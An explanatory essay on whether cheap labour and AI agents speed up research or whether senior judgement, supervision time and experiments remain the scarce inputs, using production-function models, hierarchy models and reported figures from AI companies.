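# Research bottlenecks and whether cheap labour relieves them

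## What limits the pace of research

Research needs people who choose questions and judge results, people or machines that carry out the work, and equipment, computing power and time. A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits how much research gets done, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. Laboratories have always faced this problem when they hire interns, technicians or contractors, because the extra workers are cheap, but somebody has to direct them and check their work. The same problem now arises on a much larger scale with AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools and run in a loop to carry out tasks with many steps.

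Suppose a funder offers a senior researcher ten free assistants in place of the one she has now. For her output to rise tenfold, she would need ten worthwhile questions, or one that splits into ten parts, and she would have to explain each well enough for someone else to start. Each assistant would need a bench, or as large a share of a computing cluster as her present assistant uses, and they would have to avoid repeating each other's work. She would have to read what all ten produce and catch their mistakes in the time she now spends reading one assistant's work. And no step could involve a wait that extra people can't shorten, such as the weeks a cell culture takes to grow.

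Some researchers already have something like these ten assistants. At OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, agents now work 5.7 eight-hour days for every researcher each day, up from 0.5, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). (They are not free. The median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day in October at list prices.)

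### The steps of a research project

Whether such help raises output depends partly on which steps of the work it applies to. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that make up research at an AI company and sorts them into six categories. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, modelled the list on O*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses the same six categories to classify the work that the company's researchers give to agents. The categories fit most empirical sciences fairly well.

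| Step | What it consists of | Judgement or execution |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Judgement |
| Design | Research ideas and technical specifications | Judgement for the idea, execution for much of the detail |
| Build | Code, datasets, apparatus | Mostly execution |
| Run | Carrying out experiments and keeping equipment working | Execution, apart from decisions to stop or change course |
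| Analyse | Working out what the results are and what they mean | Execution for the calculations, judgement about which results to trust |
| Communicate | Reporting findings, feedback and decisions | Mostly execution |

Research judgement, or "research taste", is skill at choosing questions and experiments, deciding which results to trust, and knowing when to stop. Execution is carrying out research that someone has already specified. The right-hand column is rough because most steps involve both judgement and execution. Epoch AI tried to split any task whose parts might be automated at very different times. It took extra care over tasks that require taste, such as deciding whether to apply a new training method at larger scale, because people disagree about those.

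The difference is also one of degree. Anthropic's June 2026 account *When AI builds itself* describes how employees' tasks at the company, which makes the Claude models, change with experience. A beginner gets a specified job, such as fixing a broken export button. Someone with more experience gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. A single project can therefore require judgement at several levels, and an assistant who needs a full specification at first may later need only the goal.

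People and agents already divide work roughly along this line. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, people mostly decided what to do and Claude mostly decided how to do it. Those sessions cover all kinds of coding, so they describe research only by analogy. In OpenAI's September figures, which cover its own research staff, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced.

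The task that takes researchers the most time may not be the one that limits their progress. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers how they spent their days. They said that forming hypotheses and planning took little time, while coding and debugging took a great deal, even for senior people. All of this work was essential, and agents could not yet do much of it. A researcher might spend two hours a week choosing experiments and thirty hours coding them. If an agent takes over the coding, she can spend all thirty-two hours choosing, but whether she then has sixteen times as many good ideas depends on where her ideas come from. If they come from looking at results, faster coding gives her more results to look at, and the ideas may keep pace for a while. If they come from long experience of the field, most of the extra hours won't produce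 more good ideas.

### Output and progress

The case of the ten assistants was vague about "output", which is different from progress. Output includes papers, lines of code and completed experiments, all of which can be counted. Progress is a gain in what a field knows or can do. More output brings more progress only if the additional papers or experiments are about as informative as the earlier ones.

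At Anthropic, the reported speedup is largest for code and smallest for model capabilities. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found the capabilities of the company's models were advancing roughly twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The three figures cover different periods, so the ratios between them are not meaningful.

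The gap looks wider at OpenAI, where agent labour per researcher rose about elevenfold. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The article gives Epoch AI's own estimate for leading models since late 2024 as 14 points a year, so OpenAI's rate is 17% higher. The comparison probably understates what the agents have done, because models that can be tested today reflect research from months ago, when agents did much less. It could also overstate their contribution, since OpenAI's computing power grew over the same period. Still, the figures rule out a simple proportion between the amount of labour and the rate of progress.

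*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reviews five measures of research productivity and finds that they do not rise and fall together. Publications per researcher have risen by between 24% and 89% with the use of language models, depending on the field and the author's background, but novelty and disruption (the extent to which a paper displaces earlier work) show no similar gain. However, the evidence it cites on disruption dates from 2023, which is too early for generative AI to have had much effect. The review also summarises a more relevant analysis, by Hao and colleagues, of 41.3 million natural-science papers. Scientists whose work used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, while the range of topics covered by the whole body of research shrank by 4.6%.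 The difference in publications need not be an effect of the tools, since productive scientists may simply have taken up AI sooner. The narrowing of topics is harder to explain that way, and it is a reason to doubt that knowledge grew as much as the number of papers.

### Why falling research productivity does not identify the scarce input

The best-known evidence that more researchers do not bring proportionally more progress comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) use models in which long-run growth is the effective number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. They calculated productivity by dividing the growth rate by the effective number of researchers, and found that across industries, products and individual firms, research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply.

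Semiconductors are a clear case of falling research productivity. According to Moore's law, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles every two years, a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. The industry kept to that rate for decades. *A dearth of ideas* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary, reports that this came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. At that rate, productivity halves about every ten years.

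People often cite this result in arguments about bottlenecks. Iyer and a fellow research assistant, in *Does AI speed up research?* (2026), take it as a sign that research taste matters more than ever, now that the easier discoveries have been made. The figures are not enough to support that conclusion. Research productivity is a single quotient with a term for researchers but none for their judgement or tools, so it would fall in the same way for several different reasons. Each doubling of chip density may be a harder problem than the one before. The added researchers may have duplicated one another's work, or they may have been competent but had too few good ideas to work on. They may also have had enough ideas but spent their time waiting for expensive equipment.

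One can even read the semiconductor record as a success for added labour, since chip density kept doubling on schedule while the industry hired 18 times as many people. Growth would presumably have slowed if the hiring had stopped, and the Association draws the same lesson for the whole economy in its summary. An input can be worth buying more of even when its average yield is low and falling.

Some economists also dispute that research has become less efficient. Castellacci and colleagues list the objections: ideas may be getting cheaper to produce, the measurements may be flawed, or the apparent decline may reflect less disruptive technology. Each of these explanations also has critics.

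### Marginal product

Economists identify the scarce input by its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit of an input brings while everything else stays the same. An input is a bottleneck when its marginal product is high and the marginal products of the other inputs are low. The size of a workforce is therefore little guide by itself to whether labour is scarce, since a laboratory with a thousand technicians can be short of them and one with two can have more than it can use. The bottleneck also shifts as a laboratory hires, because each assistant a senior researcher takes on lowers the value of the next assistant and raises the value of an extra hour of her own attention.

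Laboratories rarely measure marginal products, but OpenAI has asked its research staff a similar question: what would they give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months? The median answer, published in November in a further instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Taken at face value, a given percentage of computing power is worth more to these teams than the same percentage of colleagues. However, the answers reflect the value of having agents at all, and a team that is unwilling to work without agents may still have no use for an additional one.

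### How easily labour replaces judgement

How fast the marginal product of assistants falls depends on whether they can stand in for the senior researcher. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that gives output for any quantities of the inputs. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [aJ^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, J is judgement, L is labour that carries out tasks, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of judgement. The exponent r determines the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). The elasticity measures how far a laboratory that wants the most research for its money shifts its mix of inputs when their relative price changes. If the cost of assistants falls by 10% relative to senior staff, the laboratory raises its ratio of assistants to senior staff by about 5% when the elasticity is 0.5 and by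 about 20% when it is 2.

(The word also has a simpler use. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define an elasticity as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. That number describes a single input, whereas the elasticity of substitution describes how two inputs relate.)

If judgement and labour have equal weight (a = 0.5) and we start with one unit of each, output is 1 whatever the elasticity. The funder's offer raises labour (L) to 10 and leaves judgement (J) at 1.

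With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1/0.55, or about 1.8. With an elasticity of 1, r is 0 and the formula is undefined, but its limit as r approaches 0 is √(J × L), or about 3.2. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Most that labour alone can achieve | Value of one more unit of judgement, in units of labour, when L = 10 |
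|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit | 3.2 |

Output does not reach ten in any row with ten assistants. Even if labour were a perfect substitute for judgement, output would rise only to 5.5, because half of the original input has not grown. A tenfold rise with ten assistants would require either ten times as much judgement or research in which judgement has no weight. If judgement stayed the same, a tenfold rise would require 100 assistants at an elasticity of 1 and about 28 at an elasticity of 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, no number of assistants would be enough.

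Output in the first row has a ceiling. Suppose a project alternates between a senior researcher's decisions and an assistant's work, each taking half the time, and neither person can start before the other has finished. An assistant who works ten times as fast cuts the second half to a twentieth of the original project time. The project then takes 0.55 of the original time, so the pair completes 1.8 times as many projects a year. Even an infinitely fast assistant would only double the rate, because the senior researcher's half would remain. The formula gives the same results at an elasticity of 0.5. At any elasticity below 1, labour's contribution shrinks towards nothing as labour becomes abundant, and output settles at a level fixed by the quantity of judgement.

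If the elasticity is exactly 1 and labour and judgement have equal weights, a small percentage increase in labour always offsets an equal percentage decrease in judgement, whatever the ratio between them. Each tenfold increase in labour therefore multiplies output by 3.2. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can do the whole job without judgement, but less well. At an elasticity of 2, for example, ten units of labour and no judgement still produce 2.5 units of output. A laboratory in that position could try many experiments more or less blindly and keep whatever worked.

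The ceiling can also be high. At an elasticity of 0.5 it equals 1/a, where a is judgement's share of the work, so it is 2 when judgement makes up half the work and 10 when it makes up a tenth. Anthropic describes the direction-setting that people still do as a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If that is right, more labour could raise output more than tenfold, even though labour and judgement are poor substitutes at this elasticity. Output approaches the ceiling slowly, though. With a at 0.1, ten times the labour would give only about 5.3 times the output.

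Nobody knows which row describes research. Economists use the same function to model AI and workers in general, and the elasticity is uncertain there too. *Cheaper AI, More Informality? (2026)*, a model of developing economies, tries elasticities from 0.8 to 1.6 because no direct estimates exist for Latin America. That range includes values below and above the one at which the ceiling disappears. For AI research, some economists have tried to estimate the elasticity between computing power and labour, and others have calculated how much automating part of the work would speed it up. The elasticity can also change over time. A laboratory that learns to write clearer instructions, or to test results automatically, makes its assistants better substitutes for its senior staff.

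Research also depends on more than two inputs. Cunningham and colleagues add data and the computing power needed to run experiments, run the agents themselves, and train the final model. Any of these can become a bottleneck if the other inputs are poor substitutes for it. They also list a shortage of human labour as a bottleneck if agents lack taste and so help with only some parts of research.

Researchers who disagree about whether cheap labour speeds up research mostly disagree about which of these inputs is scarce. Iyer and her co-author hold that research taste is scarce, so assistants and agents take over the routine work while the few people with good judgement set the pace. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so cheap labour speeds research up even if people still choose the direction. Others hold that experiments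 and time set the limit, because ten assistants who share one cluster, or one growing season, spend much of their time waiting.

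## The case that senior judgement is the scarce input

People who think research judgement is the bottleneck accept that somebody has to write the code and run the experiments. But they claim that a laboratory that already has engineers and technicians would gain more from another hour of a good senior researcher's time than from another assistant. They point to the labour lost on badly chosen projects, the years it takes to train someone to choose well, and the senior researchers' time that every assistant takes up. They also point out that rich AI companies have not hired many more engineers, although they could afford to.

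### Work on the wrong question

A badly chosen project wastes all the labour spent on it, however well the work is done. Suppose ten engineers each complete one project a year, and one project in ten leads to a useful result. The laboratory could double its useful results by hiring ten more engineers, or by hiring one person who picks useful projects twice as often. The second option costs one salary instead of ten and needs no extra equipment. Choosing well is worth even more when each trial is expensive. An AI company that builds a large training run around a mistaken idea can waste millions of dollars' worth of computing power as well as its engineers' time.

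Senior judgement is valuable because it raises the share of projects that succeed, but extra labour is useful too. The number of useful results is the number of projects times that share, so doubling either doubles the total. Extra labour brings diminishing returns only if the share falls as the laboratory takes on more projects.

Judgement can be the scarce input when good questions are few. Suppose a field has 100 possible projects, each needing one engineer, and only ten are worth doing. A perfect judge with ten engineers would pick those ten, and an eleventh engineer would have nothing useful to do. A laboratory that picked at random would find, on average, one good project in every ten it tried. Labour can therefore replace judgement, but it takes 100 engineers to match ten working under a perfect judge. If the field had 100,000 possible projects and still only ten good ones, no laboratory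 could hire enough people to try them all. Somebody would also have to recognise the good results.

Which of these cases a field resembles depends largely on the time and resources a trial takes. A programmer trying to speed up some code can test every option in an afternoon, whereas an astronomer with three nights a year on a large telescope has to choose. AI research includes both kinds of trial, and researchers disagree about how well cheap experiments on small models predict the results in large ones. If they predict them well, assistants can test a hundred ideas and give the senior researcher a short list. If they don't, she learns little from the assistants' results about the one expensive run that matters, and has to rely on her own judgement.

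### The years it takes to acquire judgement

A company can rent more AI agents in minutes and hire more engineers in months, but a senior researcher takes many years to train. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argues that this training gets longer as knowledge accumulates, because newcomers have more to learn before they can add to their field. They can study for longer or learn a narrower subject, but those who narrow their subject have to work in teams.

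Jones looked for these responses in American patents granted between 1975 and 1999, and found birth dates for about 55,000 of the inventors. The average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it increased in all 36 technological categories he examined. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to change field between patents, which he interprets as a 6% increase in specialisation per decade.

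The evidence on age is the weakest of the three. The inventors with available birth dates were not a random sample, and the study counted only people who first appeared in the data between the ages of 25 and 35. There was no upward trend among people who first appeared after 35.

Jones measured the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Teams were larger and inventors more specialised in fields with deeper knowledge, but the average inventor's first patent came at about age 29 in 31 of the 36 categories. In his model, the cost of an education depends on breadth multiplied by depth, so the same education covers half as much of a field that is twice as deep. Few people would enter a field that demanded far more training for the same income, so people in deeper fields train for about as long and learn a narrower subject.

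This narrowing probably matters more for the supply of judgement than the delay does. At 0.66 years per decade, the delay pushes back the start of a career by only two years over three decades. But narrower experts can choose questions well only within a smaller area, and a project that crosses several specialities needs several of them to direct it. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor joined him in developing it, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he may have been the only person in the world who could, so a dozen junior engineers would not have replaced him.

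One objection is that new theories replace old ones, so the amount a newcomer has to learn need not keep growing. A reader of *against the burden of knowledge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replied that students still learn Newton's mechanics because it remains a good approximation under simplified conditions. The reader added that anyone who develops a new model has to master the current one, if only to explain why the new one is better. That seems right for theory, though a good textbook or piece of software can save later researchers years of work.

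Jones's data are also only indirect evidence about judgement. A first patent shows when someone starts to invent, which may be long before she is good at deciding what others should work on. And an input that is slow to produce isn't necessarily scarce. A laboratory with five senior researchers and one technician would be short of technicians, however long the senior researchers took to train. Slow training matters most when the supply of labour grows quickly. Agent labour per researcher at OpenAI rose about elevenfold, and no university could have increased the supply of experienced researchers nearly that fast.

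### The senior time that helpers use

Suppose a senior researcher has 40 hours a week for supervision, and each helper's project needs four of those hours. Ten helpers take up all 40 hours. An eleventh adds nothing, because the new project could go ahead only if another lost its four hours. Her span of control, the number of people or agents she can direct and check, is ten.

| Situation | Senior hours per week | Helpers she can direct |
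|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 per helper | 10 |
| Helpers' wages fall by half | 4 per helper | 10 |
| Helpers need half as much oversight | 2 per helper | 20 |
| Ten group leaders each direct ten helpers | 4 per leader | 100 |

Halving the wage changes nothing because money was not limiting her. It would matter if she could afford only six helpers, or if she could use the savings to recruit another senior researcher. Halving the oversight doubles the number of projects, even if each helper costs more as a result. The last row describes how large organisations get round the limit, but it requires ten group leaders who can each do most of what the senior researcher does, so judgement is still scarce at their level.

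Brooks's law describes a related problem in software, where adding people to a late project makes it later. Fred Brooks stated the law in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) and called it an oversimplification. Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law* quotes his worked example, in which three programmers have fallen behind on a job due in four months. After two months, nine person-months of work remain, so the manager adds two people. One of the experienced programmers spends the third month training them, so only two of that month's five person-months go to the job, and seven person-months of work remain. The manager also has to redivide the job from three parts into five, which wastes some finished work and lengthens testing.

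The example makes a weaker case against adding people than the law does. The original three would have needed three more months on their own. With the newcomers, the job takes 2.4 months, made up of one month of training and 1.4 months of work by five people. The project misses its deadline either way, but it finishes later with the newcomers only if redividing the job and testing it add more than three person-months of work. If the job had a year left, the month of training would clearly have been worthwhile.

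Brooks also counted the pairs of people who have to coordinate on a shared job. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is three pairs for three people, ten for five and 45 for ten. Ten helpers on ten separate projects each need to coordinate only with the senior researcher, which makes ten pairs. Brooks's law is therefore a good reason not to add people to one tightly connected piece of work, such as preparing a single large training run, but a much weaker reason not to run more small, independent experiments.

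*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) gives a more general account of how organisations save expert time. Workers learn to handle the common, easy problems and pass the rest up to experts. This makes sense when it is hard to find out in advance who can solve a given problem. Because experts deal only with the exceptions, each can apply her knowledge to many people's work.

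A later version of the model gives a formula for the span of control. In Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, each worker takes on one problem per period, and a worker with knowledge z can solve a fraction z of all problems alone. The worker brings the others to an expert, and each request takes up a fraction h of the expert's time, whether or not she knows the answer. The number of workers she can support is

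n = 1/[h(1 − z)]

For example, four hours of oversight per helper could mean that helpers get stuck on half of their weekly problems and that each of those takes eight hours of the senior researcher's 40. Then h is 0.2, z is 0.5 and n, the number of helpers she can support, is 10. The formula does not include wages, but she could support 20 helpers if they got stuck on only a quarter of their problems, or if each request took her four hours instead of eight.

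However, the formula assumes that workers know when they have failed. With h at 0.2, an expert can support 50 helpers who each solve 90% of their problems and ask about the rest. If those helpers can't tell their good answers from their bad ones, she has to check everything. If a check takes as long as a request for help, she can support only five, however often they are right. An agent that is usually correct but doesn't notice its own mistakes may therefore need more supervision than a less capable assistant who asks when in doubt.

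*Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's survey of this literature, reports that early empirical work has confirmed many of the models' main implications. The survey covers topics including wage inequality, trade and offshoring, so the support for applying the models to research laboratories is indirect.

### AI agents in a hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs developed their version to study what happens when AI agents join such an economy. All the agents have the same knowledge, and firms can run as many as the available computing power allows. The economists assume that there are more agents than people can work with, so some agents work alone. The price of an agent therefore equals what it could produce alone. If each solved problem counts as one unit of output, an agent that solves 42.5% of problems costs 0.425 units per period.

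In one of their illustrations, the agents have this level of knowledge, people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each request takes half of an expert's time in a period. Their equations then imply the following for the most knowledgeable person, who can solve every problem.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whom she supervises | People who solve 76% of problems alone | Agents that solve 42.5% alone |
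| How many | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Problems her team solves | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Cost of each worker | 0.81 | 0.425 |
| Her income | 1.6 | 2 |

The best expert directs a smaller team than before, because the agents know less than her former staff and ask for help more often. She prefers them because they are cheap. Her team solves fewer problems, although total output in the economy still rises. A laboratory that replaced good junior researchers with cheaper, weaker agents might similarly lower its costs but use more of the senior researcher's time on each result.

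If better agents could solve 85% of problems alone, the best expert could support a larger team of about 13. Her income would still be 2, because she can answer only two requests per period and so solves only two problems that would otherwise go unsolved. The agents would solve the other 11 without her. In this model, the value of her time depends on how long each request takes, not on how good the agents are.

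Ide and Talamàs find that AI agents with ordinary workers' knowledge move people from routine work into solving problems, while agents with expert knowledge move them the other way. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases, and they lose only if AI can solve every problem. These results assume that helping someone is fairly quick. In an earlier version of the paper, AI could harm the most knowledgeable people when helping was slow. The least knowledgeable people gain only if the agents are good enough. These findings support the claim that expertise stays valuable when labour becomes cheap.

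It gives less support to the claim that extra labour is worthless. Once every expert in the model is fully occupied, an additional agent still adds 0.425 of a unit by working alone, whereas the eleventh helper in the 40-hour example adds nothing. The two cases differ in what a project is worth without supervision. In customer support, solving a caller's problem is a success even if no manager reviews it. A research result that nobody has checked may be worth very little, since other researchers can't safely build on it. The supervision argument is therefore strongest where results are hard to check, and much weaker where a program, a proof checker or a measurement can immediately show that something works.

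Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only give advice. It mostly helps the least knowledgeable people, and total output is lower than with agents that can do the work themselves. But in organisations with more than two layers, an advanced adviser could also help the experts, because workers would ask it before they asked a person. If an AI system correctly answered half the questions that the ten helpers now bring to the senior researcher, she could direct 20 helpers.

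Two features of the model limit how far it applies to research. It takes the supply of problems as given, so it covers the help that senior researchers give but not their choice of questions. It also holds each person's knowledge fixed, so nobody learns on the job. That matters because junior researchers acquire judgement partly by working closely with senior ones. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of investment banks by Beane and Anthony, in which junior analysts grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that had once involved them. If agents had the same effect in laboratories, using them for execution now would mean fewer good senior researchers later.

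The model also ranks everyone on a single scale, so an expert can solve everything that her workers can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and allows people and machines to have different knowledge, so together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone. This better describes a biologist working with an agent that can draw on far more papers than she has read. Human time still limits how many such partnerships can form, because the paper assumes that computing power is abundant relative to human time. Both models make this assumption, so neither can show which of the two is scarcer in research.

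### Why rich laboratories do not hire more engineers

Some sceptics argue from AI companies' hiring that execution is not what holds them back. The companies have billions of dollars and could have recruited far more competent engineers than they employ. If they were short of execution, they would already have hired more people to do it. The sceptics add that academic and open-source researchers are in effect a large junior staff who test ideas for the companies free of charge. On this view, cheap agents would supply more execution when the companies already have enough.

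A company's decision to stop hiring engineers at current salaries shows little about how much engineering work it would buy at a tenth of the price. It stops hiring when the next engineer would add less than he costs, even if he would still add something. Suppose an engineer costs $500,000 a year in salary and overheads, and the next one would add $200,000 worth of progress. The company sensibly doesn't hire him. If an agent could do the same work for $50,000, the company would want that agent and probably several more.

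The stronger version of the argument is that more execution would be worthless to these companies, and the weaker version is that it would bring little because it would use up scarce senior time. Most replies are about the costs of employing people beyond their salaries, and these work better against the stronger version.

A company may want more engineers and fail to find them, because recruiting is slow and the supply of people who are good at this work is limited. Hiring also puts secrets at risk, since every new employee learns things that would be valuable to a competitor and may later leave to join one. Secrecy is also part of the answer to the point about academics and open-source programmers, who can't test ideas on the companies' private models and code. Few of them have comparable computing power either. These replies rebut the claim that more execution would be worthless, because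 they explain why a company might employ too few engineers even if each one would be very useful. They don't settle whether a company with more engineers would soon run out of senior time.

Onboarding and coordination are different because they mostly take up senior staff's time. If a company doesn't hire because its best people would have to train the newcomers, then those people's time is scarce. This explanation supports the case for cheap labour only if agents need less training and coordination than human recruits.

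Agents do have an advantage in training, because they can be copied. If each new engineer took 80 hours of a senior researcher's time to train, 100 engineers would take 8,000 hours, or 200 working weeks. A company can write instructions for an agent once and give them to 100 copies. The copies can also read the same code and records of past experiments, which saves some explanation. But they can't read what the senior researcher has never written down, which probably includes much of her judgement. They may also all make the same mistake, while 100 engineers with different backgrounds might not. Ide and Talamàs similarly distinguish AI from immigration and offshoring because no large group of people is as uniform as a set of identical agents. The companies' experience with hiring is therefore a poor guide to what agents will do for them.

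Speed is another difference. No company has ever been able to hire a good engineer who works ten times as fast as other people, so the lack of such hires is no evidence of what one would be worth. This is a good reply to the claim that more execution would be worthless, but a weaker one to the claim that senior time is scarce. Suppose a senior researcher supervises ten helpers, and each helper's project takes ten weeks and needs four hours of supervision a week, or 40 hours in total. Together they finish an average of one project a week, and supervising them takes 40 hours of her week. If an agent finishes the same project in a week but still needs 40 hours of supervision, that one agent takes up all her time, and she still completes one project a week. If half of those hours had gone on weekly meetings that a short project doesn't need, she could complete two.

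Even if the number of projects doesn't rise, speed helps when each project depends on the result of the one before. Ten such projects in a row would take a human helper about two years and the agent ten weeks. The senior researcher would spend the same 400 hours on them either way, but she would get the results much sooner with the agent.

Companies have since begun to buy execution on a large scale by using agents. At about $2,400 a day, the median OpenAI researcher's agents would cost roughly $600,000 over 250 working days at list prices. OpenAI presumably pays less to run its own models, but it could use the computing power for experiments or paying customers instead. A company probably wouldn't spend so much on execution if it already had enough. The spending is still compatible with a shortage of senior time, because a company whose best researchers were overstretched would have good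 reason to buy help that needed less supervision than new employees do.

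## The case that cheap labour speeds research up

AI companies may be buying so much agent labour because they have more worthwhile work than people to do it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes this shortage in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. It says there are far more promising directions than researchers, and that working on well-specified problems takes researchers' time away from vaguer, riskier ones that need human judgement. Cheap labour can therefore be valuable even if judgement is scarce, because it gives the people who have it more time to use it.

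### Incremental progress and faster feedback

Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from fixing what breaks at a larger scale, because big ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, have arrived years apart. It gives an example from its own cluster, where a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. The crashes were obviously worth fixing, so choosing the problem didn't require good research taste. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the machines, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. The search took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

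The company concludes that its models would keep speeding up research even if they never learned to choose good directions, although a test of their suggested next steps provides some evidence that they are getting better at this. If choosing directions is 5% of the work and agents do the rest, a researcher could set the direction for up to 20 times as much work as before.

She would reach 20 only if the agents needed no more direction than she used to give herself and she spent no time checking their work. Anthropic already falls short of this, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Its staff also have far more new ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. This could mean the company needs still more labour, or that the hard part is now choosing which ones to pursue.

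Big ideas may also matter more than their rarity suggests. If the Transformer contributed as much progress as several years of tuning, then labour that speeds up only tuning does not speed up a large part of progress. But people had to build and scale the Transformer before anyone could tell how good it was, so cheap labour probably helps with big ideas too.

Paleka's essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* makes a related argument about measurement. Forecasters often look at how long a task an agent can complete alone, and extend the trend until agents can do whole research projects. Paleka considers this a poor guide to acceleration, because an agent that can't run a project may still shorten the time between a researcher's idea and its result. The essay lists jobs that would help:

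- turning instructions into code, and working out what the researcher meant
- running experiments and fixing minor deployment problems
- checking code for bugs and data for anomalies
- watching experiments and raising the alarm when something goes wrong

These jobs take up a lot of researchers' time. Companies also know how to train models to do them, because success is fairly easy to score and they can use their own staff's work as examples.

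Suppose one experiment takes a researcher five days: half a day to think of it, three days to write and debug the code, one day to run it and half a day to interpret the result. If an agent cuts the coding to half a day, the experiment takes two and a half days, and she learns from twice as many experiments a year. The agent would still fail any test that required it to run the project alone, because it can neither think of the experiment nor interpret the result.

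Paleka is right that agents' poor results on whole projects don't rule out a large acceleration of research, but the essay's title overstates the point a little. An agent that can't keep an experiment running overnight will do badly at independent research and will also save its users less time, so the ability to do research alone and the ability to speed up users' work tend to go together.

### How trial and error replaces judgement

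Labour can also do some of the work of judgement itself, by trying many ideas and keeping those that succeed. If each idea has a probability p of working, the chance that at least one of n independent ideas works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of an agent's ideas work and it tries 300, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A researcher with excellent taste, 20% of whose ideas work, needs 14 trials to do as well. So 300 poor guesses can replace 14 good ones, provided that a reliable test identifies which ideas work.

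The appeal of that exchange depends on the price of a trial. At $10 each, the agent's 300 trials cost $3,000 and the researcher's 14 cost $140, a negligible difference for a large laboratory. At $1 million each, the totals are $300 million and $14 million, and a researcher with good taste is worth almost any salary. Many trials in AI research are cheap. The agents in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), for example, ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video. They had 16 processors for 27 days, so an average experiment used at most about an hour of one processor's time.

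The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are really 30 ideas in ten near-identical versions each, the chance of a success falls to 26%. It can fall further if the agents share a blind spot. For example, their approach might suit only one problem in ten, where a tenth of their ideas work, and be useless on the other nine. On average 1% of their ideas would still work, but 300 trials on a randomly chosen problem would have only about a 10% chance of success, and another 300 on the same problem would add almost nothing.

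Scoring errors harm a search through poor ideas more than a search through good ones. Suppose the test passes every idea that works but also 5% of those that don't. About 18 of the agent's 300 ideas pass, but only three of those work. Three or four of the researcher's 14 ideas pass, and nearly all of those work. Someone must then examine the agent's 18 candidates, which may take up the senior staff time the agent was supposed to save. A second test with the same error rate would remove nearly all the false successes, but only if it made different mistakes from the first.

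Some research has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many alignment problems are too vague to supervise well, so automated work on them could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. A laboratory would then be confident in a wrong answer, and more trials would only add evidence with the same errors.

### Searches with a fixed score

Tuning computer code is close to the ideal case for cheap labour, because it is easy to check whether a program runs faster. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person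 would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

The figure of 52 depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so it doesn't measure a speed-up of research, or even of real training runs. The comparisons between models and with the human are more informative. They show that agents now do this job much better than a person given a working day, once somebody has written the code and the checks.

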